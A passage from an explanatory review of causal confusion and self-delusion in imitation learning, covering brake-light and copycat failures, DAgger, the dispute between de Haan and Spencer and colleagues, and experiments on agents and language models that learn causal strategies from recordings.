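de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, argued that many of these failures have a more specific cause. They imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B sees the same image with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings this light is an excellent guide to whether the driver is braking, so network A learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, only braking turns the light on, so the network has no reason to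 start. Network B has to rely on the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well. For de Haan and colleagues, the telltale symptom of causal confusion is that the policy with more information does worse.

Some invented numbers show why training favours the wrong cue. Suppose there is a pedestrian in the road in 20% of frames, and the expert brakes in exactly those frames. Pedestrians come and go slowly, so the expert repeats the previous action in 98% of frames. The network can tell the previous action from the dashboard without error, but its reading of the road is right only 90% of the time. The best predictions from the two cues together are:

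| Previous action | Reading of the road | Probability that the expert brakes | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Clear | 0.001 | Accelerate |
| Accelerate | Pedestrian | 0.10 | Accelerate |
| Brake | Clear | 0.68 | Brake |
| Brake | Pedestrian | 0.99 | Brake |

In every row the best prediction is to repeat the previous action. This policy matches the expert in 98% of recorded frames, compared with 90% for a policy that follows the road. If the car starts by accelerating, though, it will never brake. More recordings wouldn't help, because these are already the probabilities for unlimited data.

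### Adding the previous action to the input

de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks. These were MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, de Haan and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small digit on the screen. The other received random noise instead, or in the games the unaltered image.

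Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't trained on. When run in the environment, the network that received the previous action as an input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the other network, or never earned it. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the other network but played worse.

Since the two networks differed only in this one input, the comparison is good evidence that the input did the damage. It is weaker evidence about how common the problem is, because de Haan and colleagues added the misleading input on purpose. For a more natural case they point to results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's past positions:

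| | Perplexity on recordings (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The history improved prediction but made the driving worse, although the collision counts varied a lot. Past positions are useful to a driver, so the history here contained both misleading information and information the policy could have used.

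Wen, Lin and colleagues named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). As Spencer and colleagues describe it, their adversarial method learns an intermediate representation of the input with all information about the previous action removed. It helped considerably on six simulated control tasks, where it beat some methods that could practise in the environment. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet with images as input.

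### Choosing the inputs by experiment

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs the expert responds to. Each input either influences the expert's action or doesn't, so n inputs allow 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. Training a separate policy for each graph would take far too long, so they train a single network. At each training step, they set a random selection of inputs to zero and give the network a list of which ones. Afterwards they can switch off any set of inputs and get a policy trained to work without them.

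There are two ways to choose among these policies. The first is to run them in the environment, record the total reward of each run, and use linear regression to estimate how much each input contributes to the reward. Later runs favour the inputs with the highest estimated contributions. The second is to find the situations in which the policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the policy that best matches the expert's answers.

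In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs and expert queries both identified the true causes and excluded the previous action. After only tens of trial runs, the imitator earned close to the reward of a clone that had never seen the previous action. A rival method, GAIL, needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. GAIL also practises in the environment, and it rewards behaviour that a second network can't tell apart from the expert's. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each screen to 30 or 50 numbers. Trial runs then removed the damage in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert queries were ineffective.

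The method depends on inputs that separate causes from other things. To test this, de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, so that each new input contained a bit of the previous action. These are the rewards after 30 trial runs or 20 expert queries (less negative is better):

| | Separate inputs | Mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries | −140 | −165 |

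The experiments also show that the recordings alone would not have been enough to identify the causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's current action, more than one of the true causes (0.38) and slightly less than the other (0.71). A standard test for causes checks whether an input still helps to predict the action when the previous observation and action are known. None of these three inputs added more than 0.03 bits, because the previous observation and action fully determine the next observation in MountainCar. The test would therefore find no cause for the expert's actions.

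The graph in this work is a very small causal model of the expert. For Pong, it records only whether each of 30 numbers influences the expert's move, but not what the move does to the ball. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's response to every intervention on the inputs must have the right graph. This result is much more modest than Richens and Everitt's theorem, which recovers the causes of the environment's own variables.

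Choosing a policy's inputs by trial runs doesn't depend on the causal interpretation. The procedure keeps whichever inputs lead to higher reward, and de Haan and colleagues show that it is a form of reinforcement learning. The finished policy is a network with some of its inputs disconnected.

### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure without planting a misleading input. They cloned an expert program in CARLA, a driving simulator, and gave the clone a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so the clone associated zero speed with not accelerating. Sometimes it stopped and never started again. They call this the inertia problem. It corresponds to the third row of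 the invented example, where the road is clear but the best prediction is still to brake.

They found that inertia failures became more common as they added training data. A breakdown of results on empty roads, though, is less uniform. It gives the percentage of drives that ran out of time, which includes cars that never restarted, and the percentage that succeeded:

| Test conditions | Timeouts, 10 hours of data | Timeouts, 100 hours | Successes, 10 hours | Successes, 100 hours |
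|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 1.3 | 2.3 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| New weather | 1.3 | 1.3 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| New town | 12.7 | 7.7 | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| New town and new weather | 4.0 | 42.0 | 90.7 | 55.3 |

Training on ten times as much data made performance much worse in the last row and slightly better in the one before it. Some of this may be chance, since Codevilla and colleagues also found that success rates depend heavily on the random seed. Two of their networks differed only in the seed, yet one tended to run into the cars in front and the other tended to stop for no reason. But they also report that inertia failures, averaged over four training runs, increased with more data, so the trend is probably real.

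A driver needs to know its speed to decide when to brake, so masking the speed would not be a good solution. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the part of the network that processes images to predict the car's speed as well, so that it would learn visual signs of whether the car should be moving. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds that reducing inertia leads to more collisions with other cars, because the car accelerates more readily.

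Codevilla and colleagues blame the inertia problem on the lack of a causal model, but a gap in the recordings also explains it. While recording, they randomly steered the car off course and kept the expert's corrections, so the clone could learn to recover from drifting. They didn't also make the car stop for no reason, so the clone had few chances to see the expert drive on after such a stop.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

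A general way to fill such gaps is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The engineer adds these labeled situations to the original recordings, retrains the policy on all the data and repeats the process. The expert and learner can share control while gathering data, as *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) explains, so that a bad early policy doesn't choose every action.

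In the invented example, the first clone never brakes. Every frame it produces therefore shows a car that has just accelerated, and the expert's label is "brake" in the 20% of frames with a pedestrian. Suppose each round adds as many frames as there were in the original recordings. These are the probabilities of braking in the two rows where the clone was wrong to trust the previous action:

| Previous action | Reading of the road | Recordings only | After one round | After two rounds |
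|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Brake | Clear | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

After one round, the car brakes for pedestrians but then stays stopped. It is stationary for nearly all of the second round, and the expert keeps labelling frames of an empty road "accelerate". After this round, the policy always acts on what it detects on the road. It still misreads 10% of frames, but a mistake in one frame no longer carries over to the next.

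The policy trained with DAgger can still see the brake light, and nobody has drawn a causal graph. DAgger works here because the learner sets the previous action whether or not there is a pedestrian, which is an intervention. The learner can then learn from the expert's labels that the previous action doesn't determine the correct next one.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. But it can take a lot of the expert's time. When de Haan and colleagues ran DAgger with the previous action visible, it needed hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do about as well as a clone that couldn't see the previous action. Their own method did better than DAgger with the same small number of queries, presumably because it only had to choose among policies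 it had already trained. Both methods need an expert who can respond to unfamiliar situations, and de Haan and colleagues point out that nobody should put a human driver in danger to see how they respond.

### The dispute over the cause

Spencer and colleagues agree that cloned policies learn to rely on past actions, but they reject de Haan and colleagues' causal explanation, which treats the previous observation and action as a confounder of what the learner sees now and what the expert does now. They reply that the data in those experiments include every relevant variable, so there is no hidden confounder. They argue that cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network that could represent the expert's policy. They conclude that the cloned policies failed because of too little data or an unsuitable network.

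The invented example partly supports them. If the network interpreted the road correctly in 99% of frames instead of 90%, the best prediction from the same recordings would be to brake for pedestrians and accelerate when the road is clear, so better vision would remove the causal confusion without any causal reasoning.

But the network could misread the road for two reasons. It may be too small to recognise pedestrians that are visible in the image, which is the failure Spencer and colleagues have in mind. Or fog on the lens may hide pedestrians that the expert could see. The pedestrian is then a hidden common cause of the expert's previous and current actions, and the imitability proofs apply. Spencer and colleagues concede that de Haan and colleagues are right about such cases, and that cloning fails in them even with unlimited data. The probabilities in the example are the same in both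 cases, so observing that a clone copies past actions doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes, which differ in what would fix them:

| Regime | Can the network represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every situation the learner might reach? | More recordings | A simulator as well | An expert who answers queries |
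|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Enough | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Leave an error of up to TCε | Reduces the error to about Tε | Unnecessary |
| Hard | No | No | Leave an error of up to T²ε | Not enough | Necessary |

C is the largest factor by which the learner visits any situation more often than the expert did. For T = 100 steps, an error rate ε of 0.001 and C = 10, the bounds are 0.1 for Tε, 1 for TCε and 10 for T²ε. Even an expert the learner can query helps only if the learner can recover from its mistakes, which a driver who has gone off a cliff cannot do.

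In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues run the learner in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then give more weight to recordings of the expert in similar ones. In the invented example, 20% of the first clone's frames show a pedestrian ahead just after the car has accelerated, compared with 1% of the expert's. Counting each of those expert frames twenty times would teach the clone to brake. This works if the engineer can identify them, but if fog hides the pedestrians in the recordings too, those frames look like any others.

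Spencer and colleagues think the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but their evidence for the simulator method is theoretical. They couldn't show it beating cloning on standard benchmarks because cloning already did about as well as the expert on nearly all of them. They also tried adding the previous action to the input, with these average rewards:

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone that also sees the previous action |
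|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

Including the previous action did no harm in MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found a clear loss. Spencer and colleagues attribute such differences to stronger optimisation and different networks. The averages for Walker2d and Ant fell, but results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. The comparison leaves out Hopper and the Atari games, so it doesn't overturn the earlier findings there.

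Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, also tested imitators with the previous action as an input, and gave them very few demonstrations. On Hopper, where the expert scored 3,570, cloning scored 127 without the previous action and 209 with it. Both scores are too low to show whether the input misled the clones. GAIL fell from 3,506 to 579 with the previous action added, although de Haan and colleagues had found that it made no significant difference to GAIL. Qi and colleagues treated the extra input as a change between training and testing, which may explain the disagreement. They raised GAIL's score to 1,717 by using the training simulator to look ahead before each action. This is some evidence that a transition model helps a policy with a misleading input, though here the engineers supplied the model.

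Spencer and colleagues have the better case on the benchmarks, since stronger training made at least one of the original failures disappear. But their explanation is more causal than they suggest. They use "feedback" to mean that the learner's actions influence its later inputs, which is an arrow in a causal graph. Whether an input is dangerous to rely on depends on this influence, which the correlations in the recordings don't reveal. Both sides therefore describe the same mechanism. They differ mainly on whether the engineer should identify what causes the expert's actions or cover more situations in training, and neither remedy gives the policy a causal model of its environment.

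### A robot and six distracting cubes

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method of de Haan and colleagues to a modern robot policy called ACT, a transformer with about 84 million parameters that predicts a hundred robot actions at a time. In their simulation, a robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes, always with the same colours and in the same places, lay on the table during training but not during the test.

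Their version, Causal-ACT, switches image features on or off at random during training. It then uses trial runs to choose which features to keep. Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary ACT with distracting cubes that varied in colour, position and number. These are the success rates on the table without distractors:

| Policy | Touches the cube | Lifts it | Completes the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
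| ACT | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random selection of features | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT, all features on | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ACT, trained with six varied distractors | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| ACT, trained with one to six varied distractors | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

With the distractors present, ACT completed 89% of transfers and Causal-ACT completed 96%. ACT's drop to 23% shows that a policy can depend heavily on objects irrelevant to its task.

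Chen and colleagues call this causal confusion, but it differs from the brake light case. The brake light goes on and off with the expert's action, whereas cubes that never change can't by themselves help predict what the expert will do next. Poor coverage is a simpler explanation, since the training data included no table without the cubes.

It is also doubtful that Causal-ACT found the causes of the expert's actions. Its search used 50 trial runs to choose among 153,600 image features, far too few to assess each one. Selecting features at random raised the success rate from 0.23 to 0.48, so much of the benefit came from training with missing features. The search added a lot more, but Chen and colleagues don't state whether its trial runs included the distractors. If the runs didn't include them, the search used the test conditions to choose the policy.

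The highest success rate, 0.91, came from ordinary ACT trained on more varied data, with no causal graph. Chen and colleagues object that this approach requires extra demonstrations and that someone has to anticipate what will change. Their results support the second point. The success rate was 0.34 when there were always six distractors and only their colours and positions varied. It reached 0.91 only when the number of distractors also varied, with each number from one to six equally likely.

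## Experiments with models trained only on recordings

Most of the remedies in the previous section let the learner practise or consult the expert before the final test, but many models learn only from recordings. A language model, for example, starts by learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Engineers can turn a predictor like this into an agent by having it predict an expert's next action, carrying out that action, and adding it to the record before the next prediction. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that this method can fail even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

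### The prize and the frog

The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, so a model trained on them learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

When the model plays by itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, as the recordings suggest. It then predicts a prize with probability 1, because every recording that starts with this action ends with a prize. The true probability is 0.5. The model treats its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize is, when only an expert's choice is such evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

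Let θ be the location of the prize and a the box opened. The model's inference and the correct one are:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ)

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

Treating the action as an intervention deletes the factor P(a | θ), just as it deleted the factor for the doctors' habits in the hospital example. The location stays uncertain, so the predicted chance of a prize is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A model that continued the hospital log would also make the mistake of treating its own action as evidence. If it wrote "treated" at random, it would put the chance that the patient is a severe case at 0.9 instead of 0.5, and might then prescribe the wrong follow-up care.

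In the box game the correction doesn't improve the result, because any choice wins half the time. It matters when more decisions follow. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator starts with a probability of 0.20 that any given machine is the best. After it plays a machine once, the probability for that machine becomes:

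| How the imitator treats its own choice | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence of what the expert knew | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| As an intervention | 0.43 | 0.08 |

In the first row, even a loss makes the imitator more confident that the machine it played is the best. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine, but the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. Longer play makes this worse. Once the imitator is nearly sure of a wrong machine, it mostly plays that machine. Its own choices then add an average of 0.90 per round to the log-odds in favour of the wrong machine over the best one, while the payouts subtract only 0.38.

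Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three imitators that treated their own choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine, while all three that treated their choices as interventions ended up mostly playing the best one.

### Removing the error

The correction depends on the direction of causation. If a host waited for the player to choose a box and then slipped the prize into it, the recordings would look exactly the same, but the model would be right to predict that the player was certain to get the prize. The recordings alone don't determine which way the causation runs, as the causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect.

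No error arises if the model sees everything that influenced the expert's choice. If the boxes are transparent, for example, the choice of box adds no information about where the prize is. The error is small if the model's observations reveal nearly everything the expert knew, which Ortega and colleagues think is true in many practical domains.

Engineers can also train a network to avoid the error, using what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The network acts during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts watches. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every action, samples one and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the network for giving that action a low probability. The training also compares the network's predictions about what happens next with what actually happened. In the box game,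 a network trained this way finds a frog half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 0.5.

This resembles DAgger, where an expert also labels situations the learner has created. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But self-delusion persists no matter how accurate the predictions are or how much data there is.

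Counterfactual teaching doesn't work without the expert. If the engineer has only recordings, and the network picks box 2 where the recorded expert picked box 1, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because it comes from a game where the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues leave this problem open but argue that any solution must include assumptions about what the expert might have known.

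### Retraining a model on its own actions

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model doesn't need the expert if it can learn from the results of its own actions. When the model plays the box game, the location of the prize doesn't influence its choice. A recording of its games therefore contains as many frogs as prizes, and retraining on this recording gives the right probability. Nobody has to record where the prize was, but its location must vary independently of the model's choices.

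They tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the last five were random. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so they flipped only the switches they had to and the lock always opened. A small transformer could learn the first ten digits from these games but had to guess the rest. Douglas and colleagues then had it play, labelled its failures as failures, and trained it further on its own games:

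| Training data | Delusion measure | Opens the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Games with random moves | | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is a distance between the predicted and true probabilities that the lock is about to open. A model that was certain the lock would open when the true chance was one in four would score 1.3863.

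Retraining removed most of the model's false confidence but hardly improved its play. Flipping the five unknown switches one after another tries 6 of their 32 combinations, which would open the lock about 19% of the time. The model would have to keep searching after its first attempt to do much better, and there is little sign of that in its success rate.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error about the agent's own future actions. In their card game, a player picks diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the recorded players choose at random, a quarter of those who start with diamonds win, compared with half of those who start with hearts. An agent that plays what the model predicts a winner would play therefore starts with hearts two-thirds of the time. But if this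 agent started with diamonds, it would play two more diamonds and win every time. It usually starts with hearts instead because most of the recorded players who started with diamonds lost.

If the engineer repeatedly retrains the model on its own winning games, the chance that it starts with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in finite tasks where the agent sees the full state, if the original model gives every action a nonzero probability.

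They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play as a winner would against a random opponent. With a draw counted as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it moved first and 0.62 when it moved second. After two rounds of training on its own games, those scores rose to 0.83 and 0.68. Their measure of the mismatch between the model's ordinary predictions and its play as a winner didn't fall steadily, but the proof shows only that the mismatch disappears in the limit.

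Douglas and colleagues suggest that self-delusion contributes to language models inventing facts. A model might guess that Maxwell wrote a certain paper, and then treat the name in its own answer as evidence that the guess was right. They also think that training assistants on their own outputs helps partly because it reduces such errors. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments used only small models and simple games.

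### Cloning an expert who experiments

In the box game, the expert already knows where the prize is. Suppose instead that the expert doesn't know, so it shakes box 1, listens for a croak and then opens the right box. If the recordings include the sound, a clone can do the same and win every time. The clone infers nothing false about the prize from shaking box 1, because the expert shook box 1 in every game. The choice of which box to open depends only on a sound that the clone also hears. For both actions, the factor that causes self-delusion is the same for every location of the prize, so it cancels out.

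Lampinen and colleagues ran similar experiments on a larger scale. Their environment has five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every episode. The agent first gets five steps in which it can set any variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others change. It is then told which variable to make as large as possible. The recorded expert set each variable once, inferred the graph and chose the best intervention. The agent was a transformer trained only by cloning this expert.

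In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test episodes, D was the main way to change E. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so its design did not include the assumption that what it learned about the other variables also applied to D. It still achieved close to the maximum possible reward.

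A cruder strategy might also earn a high reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of four simple rules. Two relied on correlations among the observed values. The third repeated the experiment that had produced the highest value of the goal variable. The fourth chose the experiment that had changed the goal variable most, reversing the sign if the change was a decrease. The agent's choices matched the expert's more closely than any of these rules did.

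An invented case shows how the fourth rule can fail. Suppose that, without noise, A affects E with a strength of −1 and B affects it with a strength of 0.5, and that the environment shrinks negative results to a fifth of their size. Setting A to 4 moves E to −0.8, and setting B to 4 moves it to 2, so after the agent has tried both, the rule sets B to 4 again. The best choice is to set A to −4, which raises E to 4, but finding it requires some knowledge of how the environment combines causes. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the shrinking, the simple rules came closer to the expert's choices and the agent's advantage was smaller.

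Even so, the agent may not need the full graph. Each experiment shows the total effect of one variable on all the others, whether direct or through intermediate variables. An agent that remembered these effects and knew how the environment treats negative results could do well without knowing which effects were direct.

The experiments at test time were essential. Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested other agents that did no experiments. One went straight to the goal, and another only watched the variables fluctuate by themselves. Both did much worse than the agent that experimented, though the one that watched did better than the one that went straight to the goal.

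The training data also had to be varied. The original recordings covered 1,277 graph structures. Agents trained on 428 structures still generalised to some extent, but those trained on 195 generalised poorly. Agents could handle some change in how variables combine. Those trained in a fully linear environment earned over 75% of the best reward in the nonlinear one.

In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and the agent received a signal identifying them. The expert experimented only on those five. The recordings left out some of the 252 possible sets of five variables. The clone learned to experiment once on each relevant variable and on no others, even for sets it had never seen. But because the signal identified the relevant variables, the test doesn't show that the clone could work out for itself which variables are worth testing.

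Pearl's argument about the level of association doesn't rule out these results. The recorded expert ran experiments, so the recordings are interventional data even though the agent only read them. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about scientific papers, where experimental data are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also tested agents that had to interpret images. The objects in a room differ in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earns a reward for picking up the one that is unique in the feature that counts. It has three trials to find out which feature that is, using a wand that can change an object's features. In the final trial it has no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature.

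Clones generalised about as well to combinations of features that the recordings left out. They also coped with a harder test layout, in which all three features had starting values that forced the agent to change one object and then pick up another. In the recordings, at most two features had such values.

During training, these agents also had to predict written explanations of each result, such as a statement that shape was the right feature. Agents trained without this task learned and generalised much less well.

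In a separate experiment, the rewarded object in the recordings was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the actions and rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. When no single object was unique in all three, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and agents that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations had given them information that the rest of the recordings lacked. If an expert had written misleading explanations, the agents would presumably have been misled too.

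Finally, Lampinen and colleagues turned the task into text for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example games in which the right feature was always one of the same two, such as colour and shape. In the test game, the right feature was the third. The model chose which object and feature to change, then used the results to pick from three objects. It succeeded in the test game if the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not if they included neither. When the final trial included an unexpected fourth object, its success rate stayed far above the 25% expected by chance.

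The result depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. For each condition, Lampinen and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts, judged by performance on the two features in the examples. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture. When the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature, the model did much worse with texture held out. In that version, no example showed the expert testing texture or failing more than once. The model could extend a pattern of experiments to a new feature, but only after seeing nearly the whole pattern.

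### Causal strategies learned from reward

Lampinen and colleagues' agents copied an expert who already knew how to experiment. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* that agents can also develop their own strategy. They trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a new five-variable graph in each episode, then froze its weights and tested it on 408 graphs unlike any in training. Because the weights were frozen, the network could store what it learned about a new graph only in its activations.

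One of the five variables was always hidden. The agent had four steps to gather information before a quiz. In the quiz, the environment set one visible variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. On average, a random choice earns −1.25, and avoiding the variable set to −5 earns 0.

In the interventional version, the agent could set a variable to 5 at each step and see the effects. A second agent could choose a variable but not set it, and instead saw a case in which that variable happened to equal 5. The first agent was only slightly better overall (p = 0.06), but clearly better when a hidden common cause affected the variable in the quiz (p = 10⁻⁵). Both agents did better than versions that chose variables at random, so training had taught them which information to gather.

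The interventional result isn't strong evidence that the agent learned a causal graph. All effects in this environment are linear, so an agent can answer without a graph by remembering four results. If it remembers what happened when it set a variable to 5, then when the quiz sets the same variable to −5, it can pick whichever variable was lowest the first time.

The agent that couldn't experiment provides better evidence. It earned more than the best possible method based on correlations alone, but only when the variable in the quiz had a cause. Suppose X lowers Y one for one, with equal noise in each. When Y is naturally −5, X averages 2.5, so the correlational method picks X. But if the environment forces Y to −5, X still averages 0. The agent learned this distinction from cases it only observed.

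The environment followed fixed rules that the agent could learn in training and use to infer causal direction. The variables had a fixed order, and arrows ran only from earlier ones to later ones. Every effect had a strength of 1 or −1. In the example, Y averages −5 when X happens to be 5, but X averages only −2.5 when Y happens to be 5, and this difference reveals the direction of the arrow. If the order, the strengths and the sizes of the noise were all unknown, observing X and Y would not reveal the direction. Training also rewarded the agent according to the results of real interventions, so it could learn how to interpret such differences and was not taught causes and effects by observation alone.

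Dasgupta and colleagues also tested a counterfactual version, in which the quiz had the same random noise as the agent's last experiment. Agents trained on this version earned more than those trained on the ordinary interventional version (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵). The improvement came entirely from cases where several variables tied for the highest expected value and the noise determined which was actually highest.

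Other attempts to train agents on causal tasks have gone less well. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) used a virtual version of the blicket detector, a machine from developmental psychology that lights up when the right objects ("blickets") are on it. Lampinen and colleagues report that behavioural cloning performed poorly in that work, and that a related method did somewhat better only if it was forced to explore. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that agents trained by either behavioural cloning or reinforcement learning learned the structures they saw in training but failed on new arrangements.

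### Language models as experimenters

Researchers now use blicket tasks to test language models that choose their own experiments. In these tasks, objects called blickets turn on a machine according to one of two rules. Under the disjunctive rule, any one blicket turns it on, while the conjunctive rule requires two together. If two of four objects are blickets, the six possible pairs and two possible rules give 12 hypotheses.

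Testing one object at a time identifies the blickets if the rule is disjunctive. If it is conjunctive, the machine stays off every time, which reveals the rule but leaves all six pairs possible. It is then better to start with all four objects and leave out one at a time, since the machine turns off whenever a blicket is missing. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to set each variable once by itself, which would therefore fail if the rule is conjunctive. The researchers mention that interacting causes require experiments on several variables at once.

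In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, deepseek-reasoner and Gemma3. The models reliably inferred disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones, even when the evidence for the conjunctive rule was as strong or stronger. This bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompting styles, and performance fell as the task became more complex. Adults show a similar bias but young children don't, so GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models acquired it from human text.

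The bias shrank greatly when a procedure made the models list hypotheses explicitly and then eliminated those that conflicted with the evidence. This suggests that the models could often formulate the right rule but didn't give it enough weight. The procedure, which people designed, also did some of the causal reasoning in the models' place.

The comparison with humans is less certain. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 language models with people on 11 tasks in which two causes share an effect. When the effect occurs, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely, but people adjust for this too little. Most of the models didn't share this weakness and followed rules more strictly than people did. These tasks involved judgement but no experiments, so both findings can be true.

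More recent work tries to separate poor experiments from poor inference:

- *Failing to Falsify* (2026) has models alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns, and counts how often they run a test that doesn't fit their current guess. A model with a wrong guess can run many tests that fit it and learn little.
- *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) extends a human blicket experiment to six language models: OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's chat and reasoner models. Some of the human participants chose their own tests, and each of the others watched one of these people's tests and results. Any difference between the two groups must come from choosing the tests, because both saw the same data. Each language model completed 24 trials per rule, so a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.
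- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGame*, add hidden confounders, selection bias and measurement error, which they say no existing benchmark for AI scientists explicitly includes. Blicket tasks leave these out, and an agent that passes them may still be fooled by a confounded log.

We can't tell from these experiments what a model can learn from recordings alone. Unlike Chinchilla, many current language models have also trained on feedback about their own outputs, and researchers rarely know exactly what that training included. Newer models have since replaced the ones that showed the conjunctive failures, so those failures may not apply to current systems.

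### Missing records and missing experiments

These models are limited for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose the doctors in the hospital learn how severe a case is from a blood test, and the log includes both the order for the test and its result. A clone that can order the same test will match the doctors' recovery rate of 0.64 without needing to estimate how well the treatment works, though it will also treat some patients badly, as the doctors do.

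If the clone moves to a clinic with no laboratory, it again treats a random half of the patients, with a recovery rate of 0.60. Training it on more of the doctors' records would not raise this rate, because the fact it lacks is about a new patient. The clones that Lampinen and colleagues did not let experiment had the same problem.

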